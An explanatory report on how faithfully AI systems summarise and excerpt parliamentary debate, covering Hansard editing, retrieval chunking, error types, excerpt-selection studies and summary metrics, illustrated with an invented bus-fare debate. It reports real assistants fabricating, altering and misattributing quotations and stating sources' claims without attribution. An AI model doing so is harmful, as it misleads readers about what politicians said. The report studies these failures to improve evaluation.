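# Faithfulness when AI systems summarise or excerpt political speech and debate

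## What counts as a faithful account of political speech

In research on automatic summarisation, faithfulness means agreement between a text and the source it reports. A summary of a speech is faithful if the speaker said what the summary attributes to them, whether or not the speaker was right. This matters to legislatures because officials, journalists and voters now use artificial intelligence (AI) to get through debates that few of them have time to read. The British government has a tool called Parlex that searches parliamentary data and summarises the results. According to *Parlex*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), ministers' offices use it to prepare for debates, and policy teams use it to find quotations from parliamentarians. In *New Hansard search features now available* (2026), the Legislative Assembly of Ontario, Canada, announced an AI search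 of its debates that takes questions in ordinary language.

These tools work from a written record, and editors have already changed that record before any software processes it.

### The official record

A legislature's official record is the published transcript of its proceedings. In Britain and much of the Commonwealth it is called Hansard, after the family firm that printed the debates in the nineteenth century. Erskine May, the standard guide to procedure at Westminster, defines it as a full report, in the first person, of all speakers alike. The Legislative Assembly of British Columbia, in *Hansard Publications and Guidelines for Corrections by Members* (2024), adopts for its own reporters a passage that defines a full report as one which, "though not strictly verbatim, is substantially the verbatim report". Reporters cut repetitions and redundancies and correct obvious mistakes, but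 the result "leaves out nothing that adds to the meaning of the speech" or illustrates its argument. This wording, which *Speech in the British Hansard* (Alexander, 2023) traces to a parliamentary committee of 1893, still governs Hansard.

Before 1909, the British parliamentary record was much closer to what a summarising system now produces. Its publishers compiled it largely from newspapers. Hiltunen, Räikkönen and Tyrkkö (2020) write in *Investigating colloquialization in the British parliamentary record* that it usually reported ministers and former ministers in full and in the first person, but condensed other members' speeches and put them in the third person. After decades of complaints about gaps and bias, the Commons hired its own reporters and gave every speaker the same treatment.

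The editing has been lighter since then, but it has not stopped. Two linguists, Stef Slembrouck in 1992 and Sandra Mollin in 2007, compared Hansard with recordings of the chambers. In Alexander's summary of their work, editors mostly remove features of spoken language: hesitations, repetitions, contractions, the "you" that means anyone, the future with "going to" and, often, intensifying adverbs. Other accounts of the two studies are more worrying. A 2015 conference paper, *Representing spoken political discourse in the digital era*, credits Mollin with showing that the transcripts often understate the force of an exchange. According to Harry Eagles, who shadowed a House of Lords reporter in 2020 as a master's student, Slembrouck found that editors frequently deleted hedges and signs of a speaker's attitude. Some of Slembrouck's examples show edits that changed factual meaning as well as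 tone.

The edit that Eagles watched was milder. A peer had said, "As someone who did not relish school holidays, she has in me" a person who would take the matter seriously. The grammar made it sound as if the other speaker had disliked the holidays. The reporter reordered the sentence to begin "She has, in me, someone who did not relish school holidays", and added a "therefore". The edit made the meaning clearer than it was in the chamber and the peer sound more formal.

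How much editing matters depends on what a reader wants from the record. Alexander, who shadowed reporters on and off for seven years, saw them cut "I think" where it was a verbal habit and keep it where it expressed real doubt, and he found it hard to fault any of their changes. In *The Transcription and Representation of Spoken Political Discourse* (2018), Cribb and Rochford studied Prime Minister's Questions and concluded that Hansard achieves its stated purpose, though they wanted other tools alongside it to represent performance and interruptions. In *Salient differences between Australian oral parliamentary discourse and its official written records* (2023), Kotze, Korhonen and colleagues compared recordings with the printed record for 1946 to 2015 and found that the gap narrowed over time. The modern record is therefore good evidence of who argued what, but weaker evidence of how firmly,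 angrily or hesitantly they argued it. A system that works from the text alone has little basis for telling a user that a minister "sounded unsure".

In some cases the record went wrong, or nearly did. *Unfit for Hansard* (Feldman, 2025) recounts that in 2008 Hansard credited a shouted obscenity to an MP who had not shouted it, and that the Speaker had the remark removed after he complained. In 1966 the Chancellor of the Exchequer struck out some of his own words that farmers might have taken as a slur. The reporters accepted the change, but the Speaker restored the words. In 1929 a minister corrected figures in the transcript after the sitting. Another MP had based his follow-up questions on the original figures, and he protested that the questions, though unaltered, now looked ridiculous in print. British Columbia's guidelines address this problem by allowing an editor to correct an obvious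 slip unless it "gave rise to discussion in the House".

An "official" report of a debate is not necessarily authoritative. The Speaker told Winston Churchill in Hansard (1949) that "official" meant only that officially appointed staff had written the report, and that there was "no authoritative matter in its record". By contrast, the Scottish Parliament's report becomes the authoritative record of a meeting after speakers have had 20 days to suggest corrections, according to *About the Official Report*.

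There are therefore three layers: what a person said aloud, what the record prints, and what an AI system produces from the record. Software also helps produce the printed record, since Hansard's staff use automatic speech recognition to support transcription, as Nick Smith told fellow MPs in November 2025. Researchers nearly always measure faithfulness by comparing the AI system's output with the printed record. But Hansard can differ slightly from the recording, so a quotation that matches one exactly may not match the other.

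### Excerpts, summaries and retrieved answers

An AI system can excerpt the record, summarise it, or answer questions about it. Excerpting is the simplest, since the system picks a passage and shows it word for word, without the speech around it. An extractive summary copies whole sentences from the source, while an abstractive one rewrites them. Chat assistants usually produce abstractive summaries. For a long debate, flat summarisation covers the whole debate in one step, while hierarchical summarisation covers each speech first and then combines the results. To answer a question, such as what a minister said about rural buses, the system first has to find the relevant speeches.

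A language model does most of the rewriting and answering. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, and then train it further to follow instructions. If x is the debate and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the summary, the probability of the whole summary is the product of P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) over all its tokens. Including the debate in x makes faithful wording much more likely, but the calculation doesn't include a check of the finished summary against the debate. The model produces a quotation mark in the same way as any other token, so the words that follow may be the speaker's own, a tidier version of them, or something such a politician would typically say.

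Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the usual way of making a model answer from particular documents. Software first splits the record into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a question arrives, the software converts it the same way, finds the passages with the most similar lists, and adds them to the model's input with an instruction to answer from them. Many systems also use keyword search.

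This helps a great deal because the model no longer has to rely on what it learned in training, but it also introduces new sources of error. The search may miss the speech that mattered. Splitting the text may separate a claim from its qualification, or a speech from the speaker's name. Losing the name is a particular danger in parliamentary text, where members call each other "the right hon. Gentleman" without saying who that is. The model can also still fill gaps with what it learned in training.

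### Faithful or factual

The examples from here on come from an invented legislative debate over a bill to cap bus fares. Hale, the transport minister, opens by saying, "The cap will save the average commuter £400 a year, and our pilot came in under budget." Okoro, from the opposition, answers, "I would vote for this bill tomorrow if it paid rural operators for what they lose. It does not, and three of them in my district will close." Lindqvist, an independent, speaks last and says, "I support the cap. But the pilot ran only in cities, and on rural costs the minister is guessing." The accounts, published later, show that the pilot went over budget.

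"Hale said the pilot came in under budget" is then a faithful sentence that reports a false claim. Factuality, meaning agreement with the world, is a separate property, and the factual error here is Hale's. A model that had the accounts in its training data might well write "Hale told the house that the pilot had overspent". The pilot did overspend, but the sentence is unfaithful, and it helps Hale by removing the false statement that her opponents might want to hold her to. "The pilot came in under budget" is the worst of the three, because it leaves Hale out and presents her claim as the system's own.

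For this reason, summaries of political speech need separate measures of truth and faithfulness. Politicians say false things, and the fact that they said them is itself news. Scoring a summariser only on truth would encourage it to correct or drop the false claims, while scoring it only on faithfulness would let it pass them on uncorrected. Repeating a false claim may help to spread it, even with careful attribution, and the remedy is to report the claim as the speaker's and put the correction next to it. Hansard does something similar. Its reporters leave a member's errors of fact as spoken, and the correction appears on a separate page.

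Broadcasters also distinguish between accuracy and faithfulness to a source. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public service media, and the BBC, classifies the errors that their journalists found in an audit of AI assistants. It lists facts that an assistant appears to have made up separately from answers that fail to represent a cited source. Some of its examples show that an answer can be faithful to its source and still be wrong, or misrepresent its source and still be right. Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, told a user that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined. It had accurately cited a Canadian article from 2023, but the article was out of date. ChatGPT said that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience", where its source had suggested that he lacked "preparation". He may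 well lack both, but the source had mentioned only preparation.

Attributions like "Hale said" are missing there too. Copilot stated as fact that NATO membership gives the best security guarantees in modern history, a claim taken from an interview with the Czech politician Alexandr Vondra. Asked how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs, Copilot gave the White House's explanation without mentioning that several economists disputed it.

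### Kinds of error

The toolkit sorts errors in direct quotation into four kinds, and all four fit parliamentary debate without much adjustment.

A quotation is fabricated if its words appear nowhere in the source. A summary of the bus debate would contain a fabricated quotation if it had Okoro calling the bill "an attack on the countryside". The quotation would be believable because an opposition member with rural voters might say roughly that. In a similarly believable example from the EBU, Google's Gemini gave "Putin's bridgehead in the EU" as a description of Viktor Orbán, but the journalist who checked the cited source could not find the phrase there.

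An altered quotation is based on real words but changes, adds or drops some of them. "The cap will save every commuter £400 a year" replaces Hale's "the average" with "every", which turns an average into a promise to each person. Alterations range from trivial to serious. Perplexity, another assistant, quoted a line from the European Parliament on Turkey as saying that the criteria for joining the EU "remain unmet". The original said they "are not up for negotiation", so a refusal to bargain became an observation about progress. ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau as speaking of a "stupid trade war", but he had said "It's a very stupid thing to do". The Canadian journalist who caught this thought press paraphrases were probably to blame.

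It is reasonable to hold an AI system to exact wording, even though Hansard's own reporters alter words every day, because the reporters' changes are subject to checks. A reporter listens to the recording and follows a rule about preserving meaning, colleagues can review the edit, and the speaker can object before the text becomes final. A quotation altered by an AI system reaches the reader without these checks, inside quotation marks that indicate the words are exact.

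Misattribution credits a statement or position to someone who did not express it. If a summary credits Okoro with the line "the pilot ran only in cities", the words are genuine, but Lindqvist said them. The quotation match rate, the share of quotations that match a passage of the source word for word, would count this as a success. The EBU found a similar case in an answer that credited Volodymyr Zelensky with a remark by his economy minister, although the cited article had the right name. The EBU also counts misleading descriptions of a speaker as misattribution. For example, Perplexity introduced a cousin of American vice-president JD Vance simply as a "commentator". Calling Lindqvist "an opponent of the bill" would be the same kind of error, since she supports the cap.

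Bad signposting, the reverse of fabrication, presents a speaker's own words without marking them as the speaker's. A summary might run, "The pilot covered only cities, and on rural costs the minister is guessing." Without quotation marks or her name, Lindqvist's jab at Hale reads as the summariser's verdict. A reader might not mind this in a news article, but it would be a serious matter in a summary that a parliament publishes about its own members.

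The remaining errors can occur without any false quotation. Context loss is the removal of surrounding words or circumstances that a reader needs to understand a remark as the speaker meant it. "I would vote for this bill tomorrow" is an exact, correctly attributed quotation from Okoro, but it reverses his position. In the 1929 row over the minister's figures, an edit to someone else's speech also caused context loss.

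A summary can also leave a speaker out. "Hale defended the cap; Okoro opposed the bill because rural operators would lose money" contains nothing false. But Lindqvist has gone, and with her the only person in the room who backed the policy and doubted the evidence for it, so the debate looks like a plain contest between two parties. Any short summary has to drop something, and one missing independent proves little. If the same system drops independents, or women, or speakers from small parties across hundreds of debates, researchers call it inclusion bias. They use hallucination bias for the related pattern in which a system keeps putting unsupported content in the mouths of particular groups. ("Hallucination" is the field's word for output that the source does not support.)

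Lastly, a summary can name every speaker and still shift the balance of argument: "Hale explained that the cap would save the average commuter £400 a year and that the pilot had come in under budget. Okoro and Lindqvist raised concerns." This keeps Hale's figures but omits the closures, the missing compensation and the point about cities, which are all the details a reader would need to judge Okoro's and Lindqvist's concerns. The EBU's nearest category is the omission of a significant viewpoint, which covers failures to convey how much weight opposing opinions carry. One of its examples is an answer on Chinese exports that drew on a radio debate between two opposing views but gave only one.

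The EBU warns that its categories overlap, and so do the ones added here. The clipped line from Okoro is an excerpt without its context, and it also gives him a position he does not hold. Some of these errors are far easier to catch than others. A program can quickly look up a quotation in the record, but someone has to know what was in the whole debate to notice that Lindqvist is missing or that her argument has been reduced to a "concern".

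## How accurate excerpts can mislead: studies of selection and lost context

Software that excerpts a politician's exact words can't fabricate or alter a quotation, but it can still mislead, because a sentence gets part of its meaning from the sentences around it. *Quoting Out of Context*, an entry on Fallacy Files, a website about errors of reasoning, points out that in some sense all quotation is out of context, and that a short passage depends on its surroundings more than a long one. Losing context does harm only when it changes what the words mean.

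### How exact words come to mislead

Pronouns are the simplest case of lost context. Okoro's second sentence in the bus debate was "It does not, and three of them in my district will close." A reader who sees only this sentence doesn't know that "it" is the bill and "them" are rural bus operators, but can tell that something is missing. The excerpt is more misleading when it puts the sentence next to another speaker's. If "It does not" comes straight after Hale's claim that the cap will save the average commuter £400 a year, Okoro appears to deny the saving, which he never disputed.

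A cut can also remove a condition, as in Okoro's "I would vote for this bill tomorrow", or a concession, as with Lindqvist, who supported the cap but had doubts. Her first sentence alone makes her sound like a contented supporter of the bill, and her second alone makes her sound like an opponent, so a system that shows one sentence per speaker would misrepresent her with either.

Politicians often state a view in order to attack it. Suppose Okoro had gone on: "We have all heard the ministry's reasoning. Nobody in the countryside takes the bus. I invite the minister to my district on market day." The middle sentence is complete, has no unclear pronouns and is plainly about rural buses, so a search for Okoro's opinion of them could easily return it, even though he was mocking that opinion. Fallacy Files' *Familiar Misquotations* gives a real example from John Adams, the second American president.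 Opponents of religion quote him as writing that a world without it would be "the best of all possible worlds". Adams did write that, but he was describing an outburst he had often been tempted to make, and he went on to reject it.

An ironic remark can also mislead when it is quoted without its context. If Okoro had listed the three closures and added, "What a triumph for rural transport," nobody in the chamber would have taken it as praise. A video clip might preserve his tone of voice, but if an excerpt from the printed record left out the closures, the remark would read as praise.

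An excerpt can mislead by quoting an answer without its question. Suppose Lindqvist asks Hale whether any rural operator will close because of the cap, and Hale replies, "We will publish the full accounts in the spring." Hale has evaded the question, but someone who reads only the reply would see a promise of openness. Legislatures hold question times partly to expose such evasions.

The remaining mechanism is the way software splits the record into passages, or chunks, for retrieval. A simple program may start a new chunk every few hundred words, even in the middle of a speech. In the bus debate, the break could come between Okoro's two sentences. The first chunk would then end with his offer to vote for the bill if it paid rural operators. The second would open with "It does not, and three of them in my district will close", followed by Lindqvist's name and her speech. A search for "rural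 operators closing" might miss the second chunk, because the words "rural operators" are in the first. If the search did find it, the language model might attribute Okoro's claim about closures to Lindqvist, because hers is the only name in the chunk.

Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021), in *Decontextualization*, noted that many systems split documents in this way to save computation, and that nobody had an independent way to ensure that splitting preserved meaning. Developers can reduce the risk by starting a new chunk whenever the speaker changes, overlapping neighbouring chunks, and attaching the speaker's name and the question under discussion to each one. These steps would fix both errors in the bus debate. They would help less with a long speech in which the speaker makes a promise and states its condition ten minutes later.

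### How often automatic extracts go wrong

The largest count of these errors covers summaries of news articles. In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) collected 1,600 summaries, which 16 extractive systems had made of 100 English articles from a standard collection of CNN and *Daily Mail* stories. Most systems copied whole sentences, and at least one copied parts of sentences. Four people, including two of the study's authors, spent about three months checking the summaries against the articles.

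They looked for five kinds of error. Two concern coreference, the link between an expression such as "it" or "the minister" and the thing it stands for. Two concern discourse, the links between statements that words like "but" and "therefore" express. The fifth covers anything else that would mislead a reader. For each kind, the table gives an example from the bus debate and the frequency in the news summaries.

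| Error | Example from the bus debate | Share of the 1,600 summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect coreference: the expression points to the wrong thing | "It does not", placed after Hale's promise of savings | 3.9% |
| Incomplete coreference: the expression points to nothing, or could point to several things | "three of them in my district will close", alone | 15.4% |
| Incorrect discourse: the extract creates a link that the source lacks | "our pilot came in under budget", followed by Lindqvist's "But the pilot ran only in cities" | 1.1% |
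| Incomplete discourse: one half of a link is missing | "But the pilot ran only in cities", with nothing before it | 10.7% |
| Other misleading information | "I support the cap" as Lindqvist's only line | 4.9% |

Altogether, 484 summaries (30.3%) had at least one of these errors. One of the worst was a summary of an article about an expedition to collect litter from Mount Everest. The article reported that more than 200 climbers had died trying to reach the summit. A system that extracted parts of sentences joined "More than 200 climbers have died" to "to clean up the trash", which came from a different sentence. Every word came from the article, but the summary wrongly implied that the climbers had died collecting litter.

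Most of the errors were milder than that. Only the two "incorrect" types make a summary state or imply something that the article doesn't support, and together they account for at most 81 summaries, or about 5%. The two "incomplete" types leave a reader puzzled, and Zhang and colleagues rate them as less severe. They cite an earlier study in which about 30% of abstractive summaries from the same news collection contained something that the source didn't support. The two studies tested different systems, so the comparison is rough, but copying seems to have been much safer than rewriting. The fifth type is the most worrying for politics, because the text gives readers no sign of it. It is also the most subjective, and the checkers often disagreed about it. At least one checker saw a misleading impression in 149 summaries, but the total includes only the 79 in which both did.

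The systems with the most errors were two "oracles", programs that are given a human-written summary of the article and pick the sentences, or parts of sentences, that share the most wording with it. Developers use oracles to find out how high an extractive system could score on the usual test of word overlap. The oracles often took sentences from the middle of an article, where words such as "that" and "but" depend on what came before. The simplest method, copying the first three sentences, had the fewest errors because an article's opening normally makes sense by itself. It would be of little use in a legislature, where the first three sentences of a debate may well be procedure.

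Zhang and colleagues also tested whether five existing automatic measures could find the faulty summaries. They calculated how closely each measure correlated with the number of error types that people found, where 1 means the two rise exactly in step and 0 means they are unrelated. BERTScore did best, at 0.37, and the other four ranged from −0.04 to 0.17. Two of those four, FactCC and DAE, check whether the source supports each sentence, or each grammatical link within it. A copied sentence will nearly always pass, because the fault is in the relation between sentences, which neither measure checks.

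The team therefore built its own measure, ExtEval, which checks for pronouns whose reference has changed or disappeared, linking words without their other half, and differences in emotional tone between summary and source. It reached 0.54. It was right in 28 of the 32 cases where it flagged an incorrect coreference, but it found fewer than half of those that people had found. It was almost no help with the fifth type of error. The emotional tone check, which was meant to catch that type, had a correlation of only 0.14 with people's judgements. A program can detect a stray "but" fairly reliably. It would need some grasp of Lindqvist's whole argument to detect that "I support the cap" is an unfair choice of line.

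These rates are a poor guide to what a present-day assistant would do with Hansard. The 16 methods date from 2004 to 2022, and a current language model may well choose more self-contained passages. But a news article usually has one narrator who introduces people by name, while a debate has dozens of speakers who answer each other and refer to "the minister" or "the last speaker". Each change of speaker adds to the risk that a pronoun in an excerpt will seem to refer to the wrong person.

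### Rewriting a sentence so that it stands alone

If lost context is the problem, one remedy is to put the missing context back into the sentence. Researchers call this decontextualisation. Choi and colleagues define it for a sentence s and the sentences before it, c. A new sentence s′ is a valid decontextualisation of s if it meets two conditions:

1. A reader can interpret s′ with no context at all.
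2. The truth-conditional meaning of s′ with no context is the same as that of s in c.

The truth-conditional meaning of a sentence is what must be the case for it to be true. It leaves out whatever the speaker hints at or implies.

Okoro's puzzling sentence shows how the procedure works. The editor, whether a person or a program, first decides if small changes can make the sentence stand alone. If they can't, as often happens in the middle of a story, the editor leaves it as it is. Okoro's sentence can be fixed, so the editor replaces "It" with "The bus fare bill". After "does not", the editor adds "pay rural operators for what they lose", which Okoro left out because he had just said it. That also gives "them" something to refer to. The result is: "The bus fare bill does not pay rural operators for what they lose, and three of them in my district will close." "My district" can stay, because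 the definition assumes that the reader still knows who is speaking, where and when. The edited excerpt therefore still needs a name and a date beside it.

An editor may also need to complete a partial name, add a phrase that gives the setting, such as "at the 2018 Cannes Film Festival", or delete a linking word that no longer connects to anything. Adding a few words of background about a person is optional.

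The new sentence represents Okoro better than his original words would on their own, but he never said it, so in quotation marks it would be an altered quotation. The quotation match rate would count it as a failure and the misleading "I would vote for this bill tomorrow" as a success. A system that uses decontextualised sentences could present them as paraphrase, with the original wording underneath, or mark each insertion with square brackets, as newspapers do.

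The definition of decontextualisation also allows a subtler loss of meaning, because Choi and colleagues deliberately leave out implicature, the part of a message that a speaker conveys without stating it. In their example, Susan asks whether Croatia has ever won the football World Cup, and Jon answers that the team's best result was reaching the 2018 final, where it lost. His answer implies "no", but a valid rewriting has to preserve only the claim about 2018. This omission matters much more in a legislature than in an encyclopedia. Adding "of the bus pilot" to Hale's promise to publish the accounts in the spring would make it a perfect decontextualisation, but the excerpt would still not show the evasion. Lindqvist's second sentence would lose its "But" because the word does not affect whether the sentence is true, even though it was the only clue that she had just said something in the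 cap's favour.

Choi and colleagues tested the idea on Wikipedia. In their training examples, about 60% of sentences could stand alone after editing, about 30% already did, and the rest could not be made to. The team trained T5, a language model from Google, on more than 11,000 examples. Two of the researchers then compared its rewrites with human ones on 100 sentences, and judged the model's version sufficient and correct 67.5% of the time and the human version 78.5%. When the model failed, it usually left out a necessary edit, and it very rarely invented facts.

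Even people failed on about a fifth of these sentences, and Wikipedia is an easy case. In an earlier pilot, the team found newswire and literary text substantially harder because the context a reader needs is more complex. They expected social media posts to be hard too, since those depend on a highly specific social setting. Parliamentary debate, with its ongoing disputes and forms of address, is probably closer to these harder texts than to an encyclopedia. T5 is also an old model by now. *Get the gist?*, a 2023 paper on the same task, uses large language models that need only a few worked examples instead of thousands. It describes decontextualisation as more constrained than summarisation, because a rewritten sentence has to resolve every pronoun and supply every missing phrase that an ordinary summary may leave vague.

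Users seem to like decontextualised sentences. Choi and colleagues showed people 150 factual questions, each with the same answer in two forms. Raters preferred the decontextualised sentence to the original sentence by 730 votes to 426, and to the whole paragraph by 850 to 456, with several hundred votes for neither. But the raters imagined asking a question on a phone, where a short answer is convenient, and the study didn't test whether they understood the short answer as well as the paragraph. If users of a parliamentary search tool share this preference, they will choose the version with the least context.

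The same team also found, in a preliminary test, that decontextualising sentences before adding them to a search index made retrieving answers more efficient. A parliamentary system could avoid the problem with quotation by searching the rewritten sentences, in which "it" has become "the bus fare bill", and then showing the user the words from the record. The user would still need to see enough of the surrounding speech.

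### What journalists choose to quote

An excerpt that avoids all of these faults may still be only one line out of thousands. Over many excerpts, the choice of lines can give a lopsided picture of a speaker even if each excerpt is fair. Journalists have been choosing excerpts for far longer than software has, and two studies of American politics show how they do it.

*QUOTUS* (Niculae, Suen and colleagues, 2015) matched 2,274 public speeches that Barack Obama gave between 2009 and 2014 with quotations in articles from 275 news outlets. The researchers ignored quotations of fewer than six words and allowed for small differences in wording. They counted quotations that overlapped by at least five words as the same passage, which left about 53,500 passages. They then made a grid with a row for each outlet, a column for each passage, and a 1 wherever the outlet had quoted the passage.

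Researchers hid part of a grid showing which outlets had quoted which passages from Obama, then tried to predict the hidden cells. If outlets chose passages purely for their news value, a passage's popularity and how often an outlet quoted Obama would be enough to predict the outlet's choices. When a model using only those two facts predicted that an outlet would quote a passage, it was right about 8% of the time. A second model also used the past choices of each outlet and of outlets with similar tastes. Its predictions of a quotation were right 25% of the time, and it found about the same share of the real quotations as the first model. Outlets therefore had consistent preferences that news value did not explain. But most of the second model's predicted quotations were still wrong, so much of what an outlet quoted on a given day did not follow from its habits.

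One of the main patterns the model found in how outlets quoted Obama ran from conservative American outlets at one end, through liberal ones, to foreign outlets at the other, although the model was given no information about politics. Conservative outlets quoted a passage from the 2010 State of the Union address about captured and killed al-Qaeda fighters, which liberal outlets largely ignored. Both quoted Obama's pledge to let gay Americans serve openly in the armed forces. Outlets towards the conservative end also tended to choose lines from more negative paragraphs, though the researchers measured this with software that they say misses some of the nuances of political language. Even so, readers of those outlets got a gloomier picture of Obama than other readers did, although all the quotations were his own words.

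Niculae and colleagues measured how outlets differed from one another. They had no neutral selection to compare them with, and it is hard to say what one would look like. The same difficulty applies to an AI system that picks "key quotes" from a debate, since its selections can differ from every newspaper's without being unfair. But readers who distrust one newspaper can turn to another, whereas if most people in a ministry or newsroom use the same assistant, any tendency in its selections affects what all of them see.

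The second study, *You are no Jack Kennedy* (Tan, Peng and Smith, 2018), looked at what makes a line quotable. It matched transcripts of American presidential debates from 1980 to 2016, including primary debates, with newspaper coverage from the week after each debate. The researchers took the most-quoted tenth of the sentences in each debate and paired each with a less-quoted sentence of similar length that the same candidate had spoken within three turns of it, which gave them about 14,000 pairs. The pairing kept the candidate's fame and the stage of the debate roughly constant, so any difference in how often the two sentences were quoted was more likely to come from their words.

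The researchers then asked 200 Americans, recruited online, to guess which sentence in a pair newspapers had quoted more. They were right 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. A statistical model that used only the text was right 66% of the time. In one pair from the 2016 Democratic primaries, newspapers quoted Bernie Sanders's sentence about the "casino capitalist process" 23 times and never quoted his call to support small and medium-sized businesses. Three of the five people who saw that pair guessed wrong. Wording has some influence on what newspapers quote, but people who rely on the coverage have only a weak sense of what it leaves out.

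Journalists were often drawn to wording that depends on its context. Compared with their partners, the popular sentences had more negative words, more words of contrast such as "but" and "although", and more pronouns such as "he" and "she". Zhang and colleagues found contrast words and pronouns in automatic extracts that had been separated from the text they refer to. A careful journalist can supply the missing half of a contrast in the next sentence of the article, but an automatic list of highlights may not. The popular sentences also shared fewer words with what the candidate had just said, which Tan and colleagues take as a sign that journalists like moments when a speaker changes subject or style. Such moments may be more newsworthy than the rest of a speech but also less typical of it. When participants explained their guesses, only 3% mentioned context, while twice as many said that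 the press picks lines it can twist.

None of these studies measured what ordinary readers believed afterwards. They compared texts, or asked people who could see the source whether an extract might mislead someone who could not. Such work can show that an excerpt dropped a condition, or that one group of newspapers chose gloomier lines than another, but not that anyone formed a false belief as a result. Readers may guess that something is missing, already know the politician's views, or pay no attention. To find out, researchers have to compare people who saw the excerpt with people who saw the whole speech.

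Tan and colleagues cite one comparison of roughly this kind, by Fridkin and others, from the 2004 American election. Citizens who only read news coverage of a presidential debate rated John Kerry more negatively than those who watched it. The coverage had dwelt on his reference to the lesbian daughter of Dick Cheney, the opposing vice-presidential candidate, which had made little impression on the live audience. News coverage contains commentary and headlines as well as quotations, so the difference can't be attributed to the choice of excerpt alone. But Kerry did say the words, and checking the quotation against the transcript would have found no error.

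## How faithfulness is measured and what the measures miss

The simplest test of faithfulness is to look up a quotation in the record, but most of a summary is not quotation, so researchers have developed other measures for the rest. They began by counting the words a summary shares with another text, then compared meanings, and later trained models to detect statements that the source doesn't support. Recent studies often have a large language model grade the summary directly (*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, 2026). Researchers tested most of these measures on news articles, and in debates the measures are weakest at checking who said what.

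### Exact matching for quotations

To calculate a quotation match rate, a program searches the record for the text inside each pair of quotation marks, ignoring differences in capitalisation, spacing and punctuation.

A very short quotation, such as "I agree", will match something in almost any debate, so the program needs a minimum quotation length. If the summary marks a cut with dots, the program should search for each piece separately and check that the pieces come from the same speech in the same order. Small differences in wording are harder to handle. A program that tolerates two changed words, to allow for typing errors, would also accept "The cap will save every commuter £400 a year" in place of Hale's "the average commuter".

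The test is much stronger if the program searches only the credited speaker's speeches. It will then reject "the pilot ran only in cities" as a quotation from Okoro, because Lindqvist said it. This is easy to do, since Hansard names the speaker of each speech. But "I would vote for this bill tomorrow" still passes. The match rate also doesn't cover paraphrases, so a developer can raise it by making the system quote less.

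### Shared words and similar meanings

ROUGE, a measure from 2004, counts the overlap between a summary and another text. The other text is usually a summary that a person wrote, but it can be the source itself. ROUGE-1 compares single words and ROUGE-2 compares pairs of neighbouring words. Either can give two scores:

- precision = shared words or pairs ÷ all words or pairs in the summary
- recall = shared words or pairs ÷ all words or pairs in the other text

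Precision falls when the summary adds something, and recall falls when it leaves something out.

Counting the word pairs a summary shares with its source can score a false summary above a fair one. Lindqvist's "I support the cap" contains three pairs: "I support", "support the" and "the cap". The false version "I oppose the cap" shares one of them, so its precision and recall are both 1/3. "She backs the fare limit" is a fair paraphrase but shares none, so it scores 0. *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026) cites a large 2020 study which found that ROUGE scores did not correlate with faithfulness.

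BERTScore replaces identical words with similar ones. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers that depends on the words around it, and a program then finds the closest match for each token in the other text. If sim(t, u) is the similarity between a summary token t and a source token u, then:

- precision P = the average, over all t, of the highest sim(t, u) for any u
- recall R = the average, over all u, of the highest sim(t, u) for any t
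- F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

A metric that matches words used in similar contexts can match "backs" with "support", but it can also match "oppose" with "support", because those two words appear in the same kinds of sentence. It can also match a token in the summary with any token in the debate, so if a summary attributes Okoro's opinion to Hale, the words still match Okoro's speech.

### The doughnut debate

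Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, use a toy debate about office spending to demonstrate the problem. John strongly supports a proposal to spend more on doughnuts, Paul thinks it is a waste of money, and Ringo wants pastries instead. The researchers scored four summaries in three ways.

| Summary | ROUGE-2 | BERTScore, whole debate | BERTScore, speaker by speaker |
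|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's positions swapped | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Ringo left out | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Legitimate paraphrase | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

On the whole debate, BERTScore gives 0.72 to a summary that reverses two of the three positions and 0.62 to one that reverses none. ROUGE-2 is worse, giving the first summary 0.58 and the second, a paraphrase, 0.07. Anyone who used these scores to pick a summariser would get one that copies a lot and sometimes gives the speakers the wrong positions.

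Scoring speaker by speaker ranks the summaries correctly, but only narrowly. The swap falls to 0.50 and the paraphrase drops slightly, to 0.56. That gap is very small given that the paraphrase contains no error yet scores 0.21 below the faithful summary. One invented debate is too little evidence to safely set a pass mark between the two scores. The method is better suited to comparing averages over hundreds of speakers, where differences in wording should partly cancel out. They will not cancel out if a system paraphrases one party's speeches more freely than another's, and the summaries of the more freely paraphrased party would then seem unfaithful.

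To get a separate score for each speaker, Cunningham and colleagues use a method they call reconstruction. A language model receives the finished summary and a speaker's name, and extracts everything the summary attributes to that person, sorted into issues, positions, arguments and proposals. A program then compares this reconstruction with the speaker's own speech, using BERTScore, and averages the results. If D is the summary, iₖ is the k-th speech and ŝₖ is its reconstruction from D:

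fidelity = (1/n) × the sum of BERTScore(iₖ, ŝₖ) over all n speeches

With the swapped summary, John's reconstruction shows him opposing the doughnuts. The program compares that reconstruction only with John's words, so it can no longer match Paul's.

The method depends on the model that does the extracting, so Cunningham and colleagues tested that step in two ways. They had four models reconstruct the same 147 speeches from seven debate summaries, and correlated the resulting scores for each pair of models. The correlations ranged from 0.74 to 0.86, with the highest between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Qwen3, the open Alibaba model used for the main experiments. They also asked three expert annotators to check Qwen3's extractions for 30 speakers. The annotators judged the extractions 96% accurate, or 97.5% by majority vote, and pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time.

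This is good evidence that the model finds what a summary attributes to each speaker, although 30 speakers is a small sample. It is not evidence that BERTScore correctly measures the difference between reconstruction and speech, which the doughnut scores suggest is the weaker step. Even with a correlation of 0.74, two models could differ quite a lot on any one speaker.

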